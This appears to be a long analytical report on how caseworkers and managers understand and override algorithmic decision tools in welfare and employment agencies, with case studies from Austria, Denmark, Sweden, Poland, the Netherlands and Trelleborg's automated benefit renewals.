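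For one developer, writing the software was also a way to find out what was wrong with the rules. The developer called the National Insurance Act "poor craftsmanship if you write it as code", because its chapters keep referring to one another. Programming it had also revealed rules that cancelled each other out. For example, the system had to assess how much income a parent had lost, but some applicants had not been working and so had no earnings to lose.

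Geirbo and Røste warn that where the rules conflict, developers may decide what the system does without noticing or leaving a record, much as the programmer in the invented benefit office did with "income for the month". In Norway, caseworkers joined the project and others could comment on the system through a digital platform, which gave them at least a chance to object.

Geirbo and Røste expected to study machine learning but found that the system consisted entirely of fixed rules. They made this mistake even though they had already studied the agency's work on AI, so an interviewee's opinion of "AI" may also be about something quite different from the tool the agency uses.

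### A "living form field" who wants more software

The most detailed account of the caseworkers' perspective comes from Austria. *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* reports interviews with 23 people, held between August and October 2023 at nine branches of the public employment service in three federal states. Seventeen were front-line staff, from trainees to people with more than 30 years' experience. The other six were heads or deputy heads of branches or departments who had earlier worked with clients.

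The interviewer let people explain what they understood by AI and did not define it for them. Most had already tried a chatbot, and most brought up the service's abandoned algorithm for sorting job seekers, although it was deliberately left out of the interview guide.

One counsellor estimated that 80% of the job was looking at the IT system, CVs and reports, and only 20% was talking to the client. Another, in his twenties, said that some of the existing programs were older than he was. The service kept adding functions to them, but ordinary ones such as searching and filtering were largely missing. An experienced counsellor said of the effect on his profession, "I am a living form field now". Others compared their work to an assembly line or a fast-food franchise.

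They also thought the programs represented clients too crudely. A matching system could list the occupations someone was qualified for, but it might recommend a shop job to a person who was shy, or an occupation that a client's health ruled out. Several interviewees described the result as a loss of humanity.

These people were generally open to AI, despite their past experience with software. They hoped that it would collect data, write up cases, check legal guidelines, overcome language barriers and suggest suitable jobs and training, leaving them time for what they called "real" counselling. Some pictured AI as a librarian who would fetch information on request, and many pictured it as a helper in the background who would not deal with clients directly. They agreed that people should continue to make the final decisions on placing clients in jobs or training.

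The study calls this way of thinking "taming". The counsellors could not know what AI would do to their jobs. They made the uncertainty manageable by imagining a version of AI that would do the work they disliked but still need them for the rest.

### Dependencies, dialectics and demarcations

The tamed futures differed between counsellors but had three properties in common. The first, which the study calls "dependencies", is that counsellors would depend on a more capable computer to free them from the computer. The interviewee who complained about the 80% wanted to talk to clients more, "get a decision" from the system and then explain it to the client. The AI would depend on counsellors to explain its decisions, which they would have time to do only because of the AI.

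This wish is hard to reconcile with the general agreement that people should make the final decisions, because a counsellor who receives a decision and explains it is not obviously making one. Her position would be much like that of the Dutch student-grant officials who accepted the computer's proposals, though she would have more time to explain the decision kindly. Other interviewees worried that counsellors under time pressure would follow the system without thinking.

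The second property is "dialectics", a term the study takes from the philosopher Hegel for a process in which two opposites combine into something that preserves both. Here the opposites are humane counselling and the technology that seems to threaten it. In the tamed future, the remedy is more of the technology that staff blame for the problem. They become more humane by using machines, gain independence by relying on systems, and simplify their work by adding another layer to it.

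It is consistent to want software that fills in forms and resent software that requires them. Some of the hopes may not require AI. A search function, for example, would greatly help someone who spends half the morning looking for a document.

The third property, "demarcations", concerns the limits of what the counsellors thought they could tame. One limit was the human encounter, because they said a machine could not interpret a client's face and gestures or grasp the essence of a counselling session. This may well be true, but this limit also protects the counsellors' jobs. The other limit was the institution. They criticised the documentation and the performance targets, but the AI they imagined would only help them cope with these demands, not remove them. Management could then use the saved hours to give each counsellor more clients.

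Branch managers nominated the interviewees, who were interviewed in their own offices during working hours. The study acknowledges that this probably favoured people who were interested in technology and whose attitudes their managers expected to be suitable. The hopes they expressed therefore carry less weight, but their complaints are more convincing, because an employee chosen by her boss has little incentive to describe herself as a form field. Dissatisfaction in other offices may be at least as great.

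Readers also can't tell whether branch heads wanted the same future as their staff, because the study mostly discusses the 23 people together as counsellors, since all of them had worked as counsellors. And it records their hopes about AI at a single moment, when they had hardly any experience of it in their own service.

The study contrasts taming with "counter-imaginaries", which mobilise people against a threat. It does not treat these hopes as a rival imaginary, because the Austrian counsellors were not mobilising anyone. They imagined the future from below, but within limits that the institution had set. The Swedish professionals whom Morris and colleagues interviewed hardly ever blamed technology for its failures, whereas the Austrians blamed it freely but remained hopeful. Evidently, people can be disappointed with present systems and still have faith in the next one.

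### Danish caseworkers: advice that helps to win an argument

Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, asked caseworkers about particular decisions instead of AI in general. In October 2019, they and the Danish Association of Social Workers held a workshop for 35 to 40 caseworkers. After a short introduction to AI, groups discussed a fictional job-centre client, a 40-year-old parent trained in IT who had arthritis and early signs of depression. The caseworkers then voted individually on four decisions in the case.

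| Decision | An algorithm may decide | An algorithm may advise | An algorithm should do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical documents | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the client to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The caseworkers wanted advice and, apart from the request for documents, hardly ever wanted automation. Medical documents cost the job centre money and management has to approve the expense, so a recommendation from an algorithm would strengthen the caseworker's request. It could also help to persuade the client. One caseworker imagined being able to say that an assessment was based on more than three cases, and that most people in the client's situation had benefited from the same internship.

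New Zealand's managers thought of support as better information for a decision. These caseworkers also wanted backing, which meant evidence they could cite when a manager or a client disagreed with them. Such evidence may put pressure on the client, who has no statistics of her own. If the caseworker in the invented benefit office could tell the cleaner that most people with held payments turned out to have made a mistake, the cleaner would find it harder to insist that her employer had paid late.

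Another participant wanted advice that left no record. He imagined an assistant like Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, pointing out that a client had failed to complete any of nine internships. That would be nice, he said, "but it should not be archived", because he was still the specialist. His condition makes sense from his point of view, since he would have to justify departing from any advice kept in the file. But a caseworker who wants to persuade management needs a recommendation that management can see, so people in the same workshop had incompatible ideas of good advice.

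Some participants worried about losing their skills. One compared AI to satellite navigation, saying it leaves people lost in Copenhagen when they have to find their own way. Another thought caseworkers would have less reason to talk to one another if software gave them the advice they now get from colleagues.

Later interviews and visits to a job centre raised doubts about the workshop votes. Nobody had objected to AI helping with the request for medical documents, and some had considered the decision almost trivial. But caseworkers who made these requests said that clients can take them as a sign of distrust, so the timing matters. One described a client who had used cannabis for years. This alone did not exempt her from the duties of someone ready for work, but the caseworker registered her as being on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment. Otherwise, the caseworker expected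 her to miss either rehabilitation or job centre appointments, and missing appointments would have brought a financial penalty. Advice based only on the formal categories would probably have been to treat her as ready for work.

Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify decisions when they consider them in the abstract. The votes also call for caution because only nine or ten of the participants had worked in a job centre, and each decision received just 21 to 23 votes. Many voters were presumably judging how far an algorithm could help with somebody else's job.

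### Ignoring, deferring and combining

Caseworkers who have a tool can ignore its advice, defer to it or combine it with their own judgement. Interviews with 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in Britain and the United States found all three responses. Nine said that the tool might change their mind but that they would weigh it against what they knew. Five said it had no effect on their decisions, and one showed signs of deferring to it. Two people fitted more than one description. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool and could only say what they expected to do.

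Interviewees' responses to imaginary cases sometimes contradicted their general statements. One practitioner said that risk flags would not guide her decision, but when the interviewer described a child who had five flags and had not previously concerned her, she said she would investigate at once. She may have been showing caution rather than deference to the algorithm, since following up a false alarm is safer than missing a child in danger. No practitioner said that a low score would make them drop a case they were worried about, which would have been clearer evidence of deference.

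Practitioners who combined the tool's advice with their own judgement could usually explain which data it used, while those who ignored the advice often could not, even when they had received the same training. Some of the latter wrongly believed that the tool took no account of written case notes. Being able to influence the tool also seemed to matter. Of two practitioners who used the same tool with the same out-of-date information, one had complained without result and ignored it, while the other, whose employer had invited her to help improve the data, was content to use it. The sample is too small to establish causes, but these suggestions agree with what American front-line staff told Kawakami and colleagues about wanting to influence a tool's design.

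Managers will not necessarily get more objective decisions from staff who combine the two. Seven of the nine also let a recent memory or a fixed belief sway them when discussing the imaginary cases. Several said they would treat a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

### One word, several promises

The answers from managers and caseworkers sound compatible until one sets them next to each other.

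| Question | Managers and agency leaders | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Matching clients with suitable help and lowering long-term costs (New Zealand) | Taking over documentation (Austria) and backing up a decision (Denmark) |
| What happens to discretion? | Staff keep it, because the tool only informs them (New Zealand, United States) | They want to keep it, and fear that they or their colleagues will stop thinking (Austria, Denmark) |
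| Where does saved time go? | To clients who need more help (New Zealand) | To conversations with clients, they hope (Austria), though new tools also bring new data entry (United States) |
| Who is responsible? | Staff, who should not apply the output blindly (New Zealand) | They are, but other people may use the output against them (United States) |

The columns cover different countries and tools, so they do not measure a gap between managers and caseworkers in any one office. They do show that people can use the same words to describe different systems. When a New Zealand manager and an Austrian counsellor both say that software should support staff, the manager may mean a system that has already selected the clients, while the counsellor may mean one that types up the notes.

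All three tools formally preserve the caseworker's discretion, but they differ in how hard it is to use. With the New Zealand menu, a caseworker who disagrees can choose another service from the list, with little consequence. With the matching tool, the caseworker has to recommend that the client move to another stream, which may be full. Disagreeing would be much harder with the American tool for deciding when children could return to their parents. A worker who piloted it expected lawyers to cite a low risk score in court while staff were insisting that the home was violent and the family was not ready.

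People can also mean different things by "saved time". McIntyre reports that the New Zealand ministry put the gains from earlier automation back into its services, so the managers' promise had some institutional support, while the Austrian counsellors were expressing a hope. In the invented benefit office, the manager and the caseworker could both welcome the hours that the renewal tool saves and not realize they disagreed until the manager announced how she intended to use them.

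Managers and caseworkers may differ most in what they mean by the word "responsibility". A manager who says that a human always decides is offering the public a safeguard. To the caseworker, this also means that she will be to blame if she follows bad advice, and perhaps if she rejects good advice. Managers can therefore regard human control as a concession to staff, while staff experience it as a risk.

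### Generative assistants

By the time of the 2023 interviews, staff at the Austrian job centres had their own experience with chatbots. The hope that AI would write up cases and overcome language barriers was therefore partly about chatbots.

Some newer research concerns officials with other duties. Masegosa-Sánchez, Quevedo-Redondo and Berrocal-Gonzalo (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in public institutional communication offices*, see new opportunities and ethical challenges for the offices that handle public institutions' communication. *Public services, chatbots, and new organisational challenges for local administrations* examines chatbots and employees' use of AI tools in Italian local government through 26 in-depth interviews. Use was uneven and still experimental. Interviewees widely considered chatbots potentially beneficial, but the chatbots' usefulness depended heavily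 on the quality of the information behind them. The administrations were also short of skills and poorly coordinated.

The Italian findings resemble the Austrian ones, with optimism about the new tool alongside trouble with the underlying systems. The Italian findings do not establish that managers and caseworkers disagree about generative assistants the way they disagree about scores and matching tools. A communication officer can rewrite a draft they dislike before anyone else sees it, and the draft does not determine whether someone can pay the rent.

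A different problem would arise if the benefit office gave its caseworker a language model that summarised each held file in a paragraph. The manager could count the minutes saved on every case, and the caseworker would get the relief from paperwork that the Austrian counsellors wanted. But if the summary of the cleaner's file omitted a letter about her employer's late payments, the caseworker would have nothing on her screen to disagree with. She could find the letter only by reading the whole file, which would use up the time the summary was meant to save.

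## Decision records and experiments: whether staff act on what they say

Caseworkers in Austria and Denmark told interviewers that people should make the final decision, and managers in New Zealand said that their staff still had that discretion. Researchers can test such statements against an agency's decision records. When software makes a recommendation and an official then decides, the records can show how often the decision differs from the recommendation, across thousands of cases and for staff who would not agree to an interview.

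If people use a tool according to what they think it is for, the records should show it. In the invented benefit office, a caseworker who believes the tool exists to give everyone the same answer has a reason to follow it even when she has doubts, while a colleague who sees it as a rough first sorting of easy and hard cases does not.

### What an override rate measures

An override rate is the share of recommendations that officials depart from. Suppose the renewal tool gains a function that recommends whether to pay each held payment in full or reduce it. Caseworkers at three neighbouring offices start using it, and at each office they receive 1,000 recommendations and depart from 40, so all three offices have an override rate of 4%.

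| | Files that caseworkers read | Recommendations they disagree with | Recommendations they change | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| Second office | 200 | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| Third office | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 4% |

In the first office, caseworkers trust the tool because they have found it right 96% of the time. Caseworkers in the second office have time to read only a fifth of the files and accept the tool's recommendations on the rest without reading them. Those in the third office disagree with one in five recommendations, but each change requires a written justification and a manager's signature, so they change only the 40 worst cases. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could conclude that all three offices were happy with the tool.

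The rate also misses anything that staff change before the recommendation, as with the edited scores in Wisconsin.

### How often Swedish caseworkers depart from the tool

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed the Swedish public employment service's records from 2022. A newly unemployed person registers online and books a remote meeting with a caseworker. The agency's tool uses 26 pieces of information, drawn from the person's answers, the agency's own records and postcode statistics, to estimate the chance that the person will find work without help within six months. It then recommends independent search, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as training or a language course. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it. The score threshold rises after several months of unemployment, so the same score can later lead to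 a different recommendation.

The data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, who departed from the tool in 13.5% of cases on average. They departed from it in 9.3% of cases when it recommended independent search, as it did about nine times out of ten, and in 53.7% when it recommended a programme of any kind. Decisions about people whom the tool recommended for a programme were therefore not very close to fully automated, although a researcher quoted in Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025) considers the agency's risk assessments and profiling the closest Sweden comes to fully automated AI decisions by public authorities.

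However, the 53.7% may overstate how often caseworkers disagreed with the tool. The database has no single field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred many decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone who was due to start a training course but found a job first could count as an override.

The effort needed to depart from the tool's recommendation also varied. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance against the recommendation. The agency strongly advised against withholding recommended assistance, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason. Other departures required no extra steps.

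The recorded reasons suggest that many overrides had little to do with distrust. When caseworkers moved someone from job search assistance to independent search, the most common reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job (1,164 people). Another 448 were ineligible because they sat on a company's board, and 295 were already getting help from an organisation financed by employers and unions. In 502 cases the caseworker thought the person had a good chance of finding work alone, which comes closer to disagreeing with the prediction. Another 195 people had declined the offer.

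Recorded reasons can be misleading if the software limits what staff can write. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings* concerns a different kind of decision at the agency, the removal of jobseekers from its register. Case officers had to choose one of eight preset justifications, which they could add to but not replace with their own words. The profiling records have less of this problem, because caseworkers wrote 86% of their reasons as free text.

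### Whether the departures helped

Jobseekers choose a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they will see, and the agency assigns caseworkers to the slots more or less at random. Different caseworkers therefore see similar jobseekers, so Rambjer could compare the results of caseworkers who often departed from the tool with those of caseworkers who seldom did.

If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, they would have left 91% of people to search for work independently. They left 87.4%, so on balance they gave more help than the algorithm recommended. But they seem to have been worse than the algorithm at choosing who could manage without help. Rambjer estimates that if the algorithm had picked the same number of people to search alone, the share of them in full-time work within six months would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. One caseworker in five did better than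 the algorithm.

At the average override rate, the share of all jobseekers who found full-time work within six months was also about 1.4 percentage points lower than it would have been without overrides. Within 12 months the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A year may be too short to judge training, since people on a course have less time to look for work and may benefit only later.

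Bad predictions do not seem to explain everything. When caseworkers wrote that someone had good job prospects, they were right more often than chance. The employment rate in that group was 6.8 percentage points above the 55.6% benchmark for jobseekers in general, though people the tool recommended for assistance may differ from other jobseekers. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims, such as giving programmes to those they expected to benefit most, and were not very good at identifying those people.

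This conclusion is about what caseworkers were trying to do, but it is based on the results of their decisions. The agency's records cannot show whether a caseworker had misjudged the effect of a course, wanted to respect a client's wishes, or thought that nobody should have to look for work alone. A caseworker with that last view might see the employment figures and still find no reason to change her decisions.

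The study also found that the tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers narrowed this gap by assigning programmes to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives, so most of the change came from giving more programmes to natives. Employment among natives then fell slightly, while employment among immigrants did not measurably change.

Rambjer describes the tool's pattern as a bias against natives, because a programme is a form of help and the gap between the two groups was larger than their job prospects justified. The Flemish model had seemed to discriminate against people of foreign origin because it more often misclassified them as high-risk. Whether extra attention from a job centre is an advantage depends on what one thinks it is for. Swedish jobseekers can lose benefits if they refuse a programme, and some would presumably have preferred not to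 be selected.

The agency replaced this version in April 2023. In its own tests, the old model was correct in 68% of classifications and the new one in 74.9%, compared with 57% for random classification. Caseworkers can now see which factors mattered most and can override the tool in any direction without approval, so the rates from 2022 may not apply to the current system.

### What "legal certainty" means at the same agency

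The Swedish agency has defended its tool as efficient and good for legal certainty, the principle that official decisions should be lawful and predictable. In 2021, a researcher interviewed 15 of its managers, strategists and officials about this. Officials complained that the tool was often wrong. One said it made "completely insane decisions", such as rating a person with a degree and relevant experience as too far from the labour market to benefit from job support. Yet most interviewees, including several critics, thought it improved legal certainty because everyone went through the same template.

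They used "legal certainty" in a narrow sense, to mean that the procedure is the same for everyone. Such a procedure can still fail to deliver what the law promises, which in Sweden includes a plan adapted to the individual jobseeker. One official used the broader meaning and said that a decision could be legally certain only if the agency could consider a person's particular problems. Managers and officials otherwise agreed that uniformity was valuable.

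The agency's records show much less uniformity. In Rambjer's data, individual caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search independently. Some of this spread is due to chance, because some caseworkers had relatively few cases. But a caseworker's decisions about other clients helped predict her decision about the next one. Two people with the same history and the same recommendation could therefore get different decisions if their booking times gave them different caseworkers.

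The interviewees also said they had very little room to depart from the tool, and one mentioned instructions to minimise personal interpretation. The rates from the following year are hard to reconcile with this, especially for people recommended for a programme. The rules or their enforcement may have changed, or the interviewees may have worked in other offices. Some overrides may also have seemed too routine to mention. Staff who remove a client from a programme because the client is about to start a job probably don't think of this as overriding the tool.

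The two studies cannot show whether officials who praised uniformity followed the tool more closely than those who did not, because one has data only on opinions and the other only on decisions.

### Poland: three profiles and a hidden formula

Poland's ministry of labour began work on its profiling system in 2012, when unemployment had reached 13.4%. Job centres were short of staff and money. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had taken part in a programme to help them find work, although about 90% belonged to groups with legal priority. Job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry could not tell them whom to choose. Profiling, introduced in 2014, gave the ministry some influence over their choices.

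The tool was a questionnaire with 24 items. Eight came from registration data such as age, gender and education. A caseworker asked the other 16 questions in an interview and selected from preset answers. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, with more points for poorer prospects. It used the points to calculate two scores, for how far the person was from having a job and how ready they were to take one, and then recommended one of three profiles. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reports the share of people in each profile.

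| Profile | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement and, if justified, selected other services | 2% |
| II | The widest range, including counselling, training and subsidised work, if funds allowed | 65% |
| III | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that hardly existed | 33% |

People in profile II could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but the state offered them very little help finding any. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* concludes that profiling excluded many people from support, blurred the criteria for getting it and took away the right of appeal.

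### How the Polish rules became software

In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the questionnaire with the legislation. The statute required help "appropriate" to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for job centres to consider but gave no weights for them. The software needed fixed answers and scores, which changed the meaning of the rules.

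The regulation listed a person's reasons for registering as one factor, but the questionnaire asked for only one main reason. It treated registering for benefits or health insurance as a sign of lower employability, although unemployed people had a legal right to both. Another factor was "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements". For this, the questionnaire asked what people would do to improve their chances, and one of the answers that counted in their favour was working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

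The ministry drafted the questions and initial scores with managers and front-line staff from eight job centres, largely through discussion. Programmers were not responsible for these choices, although Bovens and Zouridis's account of system designers would lead one to expect that they were. A statistician joined later, with a narrow task. The first version existed by January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute in March 2014. Because the draft law was still secret, one participant recalled, "we did some things a bit in the dark".

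The ministry also had the formula adjusted until it put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) also found that the designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance, and that the data on unemployed people were unreliable. Based on the shares HIIG reported, the system missed the target for profile I by a wide margin.

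The people behind the system wanted it for different reasons. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, they justified it publicly as a way to standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient". Inside the ministry, officials also hoped to regain control over job centres and to manage the shortage of money by giving fewer people priority. The job-centre staff on the design team wanted to filter out people who had registered for health insurance and were not looking for work. One participant described the tool as a slight improvement on a law that worked badly and that nobody could get changed.

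These purposes were compatible enough for one questionnaire to serve them all. The official justification left out two of them, which explain some of the oddest questions.

### Why Polish caseworkers rarely said no

Caseworkers seldom rejected the profile that the tool recommended. Delobelle and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of 99.4%, which implies changes in 0.6% of cases, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4%. The two figures may cover different periods.

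In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) combined interviews, documents and statistics, and found that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. They trace this to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local management, working conditions and differences in how much responsibility individuals took for the decision. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) adds factors related to professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental shortcuts that lead people to over-rely on computers.

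One obstacle, similar to the one at the third office in the worked example, was that staff had to explain changing a profile but not accepting it. In *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024), a review of research from several countries, Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang report similar criticism elsewhere that system design limits caseworkers' discretion and makes it hard for jobseekers to reject a score.

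Polish caseworkers could also disagree less visibly, because they entered most of the answers themselves. Some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, then accepted it. HIIG describes three ways of using the tool, all of which could look like agreement in a count of overrides. Many caseworkers treated the computer's result as final, others made it part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. The first two resemble the deferring and combining that practitioners in British and American children's services described in interviews.

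The ministry took the consistency at face value and reported in 2015 that uniform criteria had significantly reduced the variation between employees' decisions. It may have been partly right, since many caseworkers did defer to the software. But an official who relied on the override rate would also have counted caseworkers who worked around the tool as evidence of its success.

### The constitutional challenge

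The ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew how it worked. HIIG reports that many tried to game the system anyway. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish anti-surveillance group, went to court, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. Much of what researchers know about the algorithm comes from the documents the ministry then had to release.

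Poland's Ombudsman had meanwhile taken the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal found the rules unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation rather than a statute specified which personal data the job centres could use. The government, which had changed since the system was introduced, withdrew it in 2019. GISWatch, a publication on the information society and human rights, calls the outcome a successful human rights intervention.

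The ruling was narrower than that description suggests. Parliament could have moved the list of data into the statute and kept the same questions, scores and target shares. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that this would have left the differences between the law and the algorithm in place. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the Tribunal rejected the ministry's idea of what profiling was for.

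### Experiments on selective advice-taking

Decision records show what officials did, but it is hard to tell why. In an experiment, researchers can give people the same case, vary one feature of the advice and see whether their decisions change.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer despite warning signs from other sources. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants showed this tendency, and the source of the advice, algorithm or expert,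 made no difference.

The third experiment is the most relevant to public offices because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They had run the experiment shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, a public controversy had changed how officials used advice, as research on imaginaries would predict. But they had no comparable results from civil servants before the scandal, so this explanation is untested.

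Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen examined the effect of professional judgement rather than stereotypes in *'Just like I thought'* (2023). They showed more than 100 Dutch police officers realistic imitation predictive policing software. Each officer received recommendations that either matched or contradicted their intuitive judgement, with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the matching recommendations more, but the explanations had no effect on their trust.

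This result is only partly worrying. It is reasonable to be more confident when two sources agree, and an officer who rejects a recommendation that looks wrong is doing what human oversight is meant to do. But an officer with a mistaken hunch will reject good advice just as readily. The result also adds a fourth explanation for a low override rate, since the tool may mostly recommend what staff would have done anyway.

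Participants in experiments like these have no clients queuing and no manager checking their figures, and both pressures seem to have mattered in Poland. Field experiments are more realistic, but they can fail because staff can ignore the tool, as they can in ordinary work. Rambjer describes a Swiss pilot from the 2000s in which randomly selected caseworkers received a statistical tool for choosing programmes. They followed it so little that their clients' employment did not differ significantly from that of other caseworkers' clients. A field experiment with the Scandinavian caseworkers who ignored the icons on their screens would have had the same problem.

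### Connecting a purpose to a decision

All these experiments measured or manipulated what people thought about a case, a group or a piece of advice, but none varied what people thought the tool was for. Two police officers might both reject the same recommendation because it contradicts their hunch, even if one thinks predictive software exists to save petrol and the other thinks it exists to prevent burglaries.

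The Swedish agency would be a good place to test whether staff act on what they say, because its caseworkers see comparable people. Researchers could ask new caseworkers what they think the tool is for before they start using it, then follow their decisions for a year. If those who answered "the same treatment for everyone" overrode 8% of recommendations and those who answered "a first sorting" overrode 18%, that would be good evidence that people's ideas about a tool's purpose are related to how they use it. If both groups overrode 13%, the researchers would have to doubt whether the difference in their answers mattered for this decision.

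Even the first result would not show that there are two socio-technical imaginaries, because the caseworkers might have learned their answers in a training course and have no wider future in mind.

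## Lawsuits, complaints and public disputes: who gets to define the system

Colleagues can use the same software for years without having to say what they think it is for. An agency must say what its software is when it faces a lawsuit or formal complaint, or has to answer a journalist, a union or a data protection authority, and its opponents must offer their own description. The description matters because the law has different rules for a decision, for advice to an official who decides, and for a document in a public archive.

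### Automated renewals in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality with about 46,000 residents, introduced automated decisions in 2017 on social assistance, which covers all or part of the cost of housing, food, clothing, telephone and internet access. A caseworker handles every first application. Recipients have to reapply each month, and software processes these renewals by following a fairly simple decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions. It checks facts such as the applicant's income against the databases of the Tax Agency and other public bodies. The software closely resembles the renewal tool in the invented benefit office.

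The number of staff working on applications fell from eleven to three. In the same year, 450 residents stopped relying on the benefit, compared with about 168 five years earlier. The software was not the only cause of this increase, and the municipality does not claim it was. The municipality had also started a broad programme to bring long-term unemployed people back to work.

Trelleborg became one of Sweden's best-known examples of automation, and an innovation programme prepared other municipalities to copy it. Critics asked whether a municipality could lawfully delegate decisions to software, whether outsiders could inspect how it worked, and what would happen to civil servants' jobs. A media researcher studied two of the resulting disputes using interviews, legal documents and press coverage, and found that the parties disagreed about what kind of thing the software was.

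### The robot called Ernst

The municipality's project leader described the system as support for decisions that people make. She argued in October 2018 that entitlement to social assistance depends mainly on whether the applicant is available for work, which a civil servant judges. Each case is also assigned to a civil servant who is formally accountable for it. The software makes some smaller decisions, but she said that "in that sense, we do not have fully automated decisions".

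This description is reasonable when availability for work is in doubt, but less convincing when the dispute is about money. If the cleaner in the invented office lived in Trelleborg and her employer paid her late, her problem would be the income figure, which the software checks. Nobody would question her willingness to work.

The staff had earlier pictured the system differently. At a brainstorming day, a working group found it hard to relate to an algorithm, so they drew it on a flip chart, each person adding a part. The head of administration at the time named the drawing Ernst, and the media picked up the name. By late 2018 the staff had stopped using it. The project leader said they had taught themselves to speak of "automated handling", and pointed out that no R2D2 was walking around the corridor.

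The municipality still referred to a robot in its publicity. In a 2019 email signature, it promised that when robots do the processing, "the municipality takes care of the citizens". On a web page for applicants in 2020, it said that "the robot" performed its tasks in the same way as a caseworker. This was presumably meant to reassure applicants, but it fits badly with the claim that the software only supports a caseworker's decision.

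The municipality had reasons to call the system both a robot and "decision support". A robot is easy to explain to the public and makes a small municipality look advanced. The civil servant who told the story of Ernst was proud to be part of the first such project in Sweden. "Decision support" is duller but safer if somebody asks who made a decision and whether they had the authority.

### The journalist's source code and the union's screenshots

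Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, wanted to see the system's source code. The municipality did not give it to him, and the Danish company that had written the software sent him back to the municipality. Ramel then relied on a Swedish principle, dating from 1766, that the public may read official records. If the code was an official record, the public could read it whether the software made decisions or only supported them.

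An administrative court of appeal agreed with Ramel on 21 February 2020. It reasoned that the company had developed the software for the needs of the municipality, which now owned it, so it was not a licensed product in which a company still had a commercial interest. The court also thought that releasing the code to him would not harm any individual.

Journalists at the newspaper *Dagens Samhälle* then made their own request for the code. The municipality forwarded the request to the Danish company, which supplied the code, and the municipality passed the files on without a security check. A group of data journalists examined the files and found names, personal identity numbers and information about elderly people's home care.

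The court's reasoning about the code may have been sound, since a program does not need to contain anybody's name. But the files the company delivered evidently contained more than instructions. An official who thinks of software as a robot or a form of support may not check it for personal data the way they would check a folder of letters. By treating the code as an official record, the court also made somebody responsible for reading it before release.

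Under this ruling, a municipality that licenses a standard product might be able to refuse a similar request because the supplier still has commercial interests. The supplier of the American city's road-assessment tool likewise refused to explain it. The public could therefore have more access to software custom-made for one municipality than to a product that forty municipalities use.

Simon Vinge was chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union whose members include social workers. In June 2018 he began asking Trelleborg for "meaningful information" about how the system made decisions, a phrase he took from a Swedish government report on digital administration. The union wanted information that a person without programming knowledge could understand, so source code would not have helped. After several conversations and a short film about the process, Vinge asked for screenshots of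 what caseworkers saw. He waited almost a year, then reported the municipality to the Parliamentary Ombudsman for the delay and for failing to explain its decisions.

He received a picture of the decision tree in reply. The Ombudsman had still not responded by autumn 2020. It can issue opinions and start legal proceedings, but it could not have penalised the municipality directly.

In a newspaper article in January 2020, Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, went further and argued that the municipality's rules on who may take decisions did not cover the software, and that the robot was therefore acting illegally. Trelleborg had used the word "robot" to make its system seem approachable, but the union used it to suggest that something other than an authorised official was exercising public power.

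| | What the software is | What follows for responsibility | What outsiders can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
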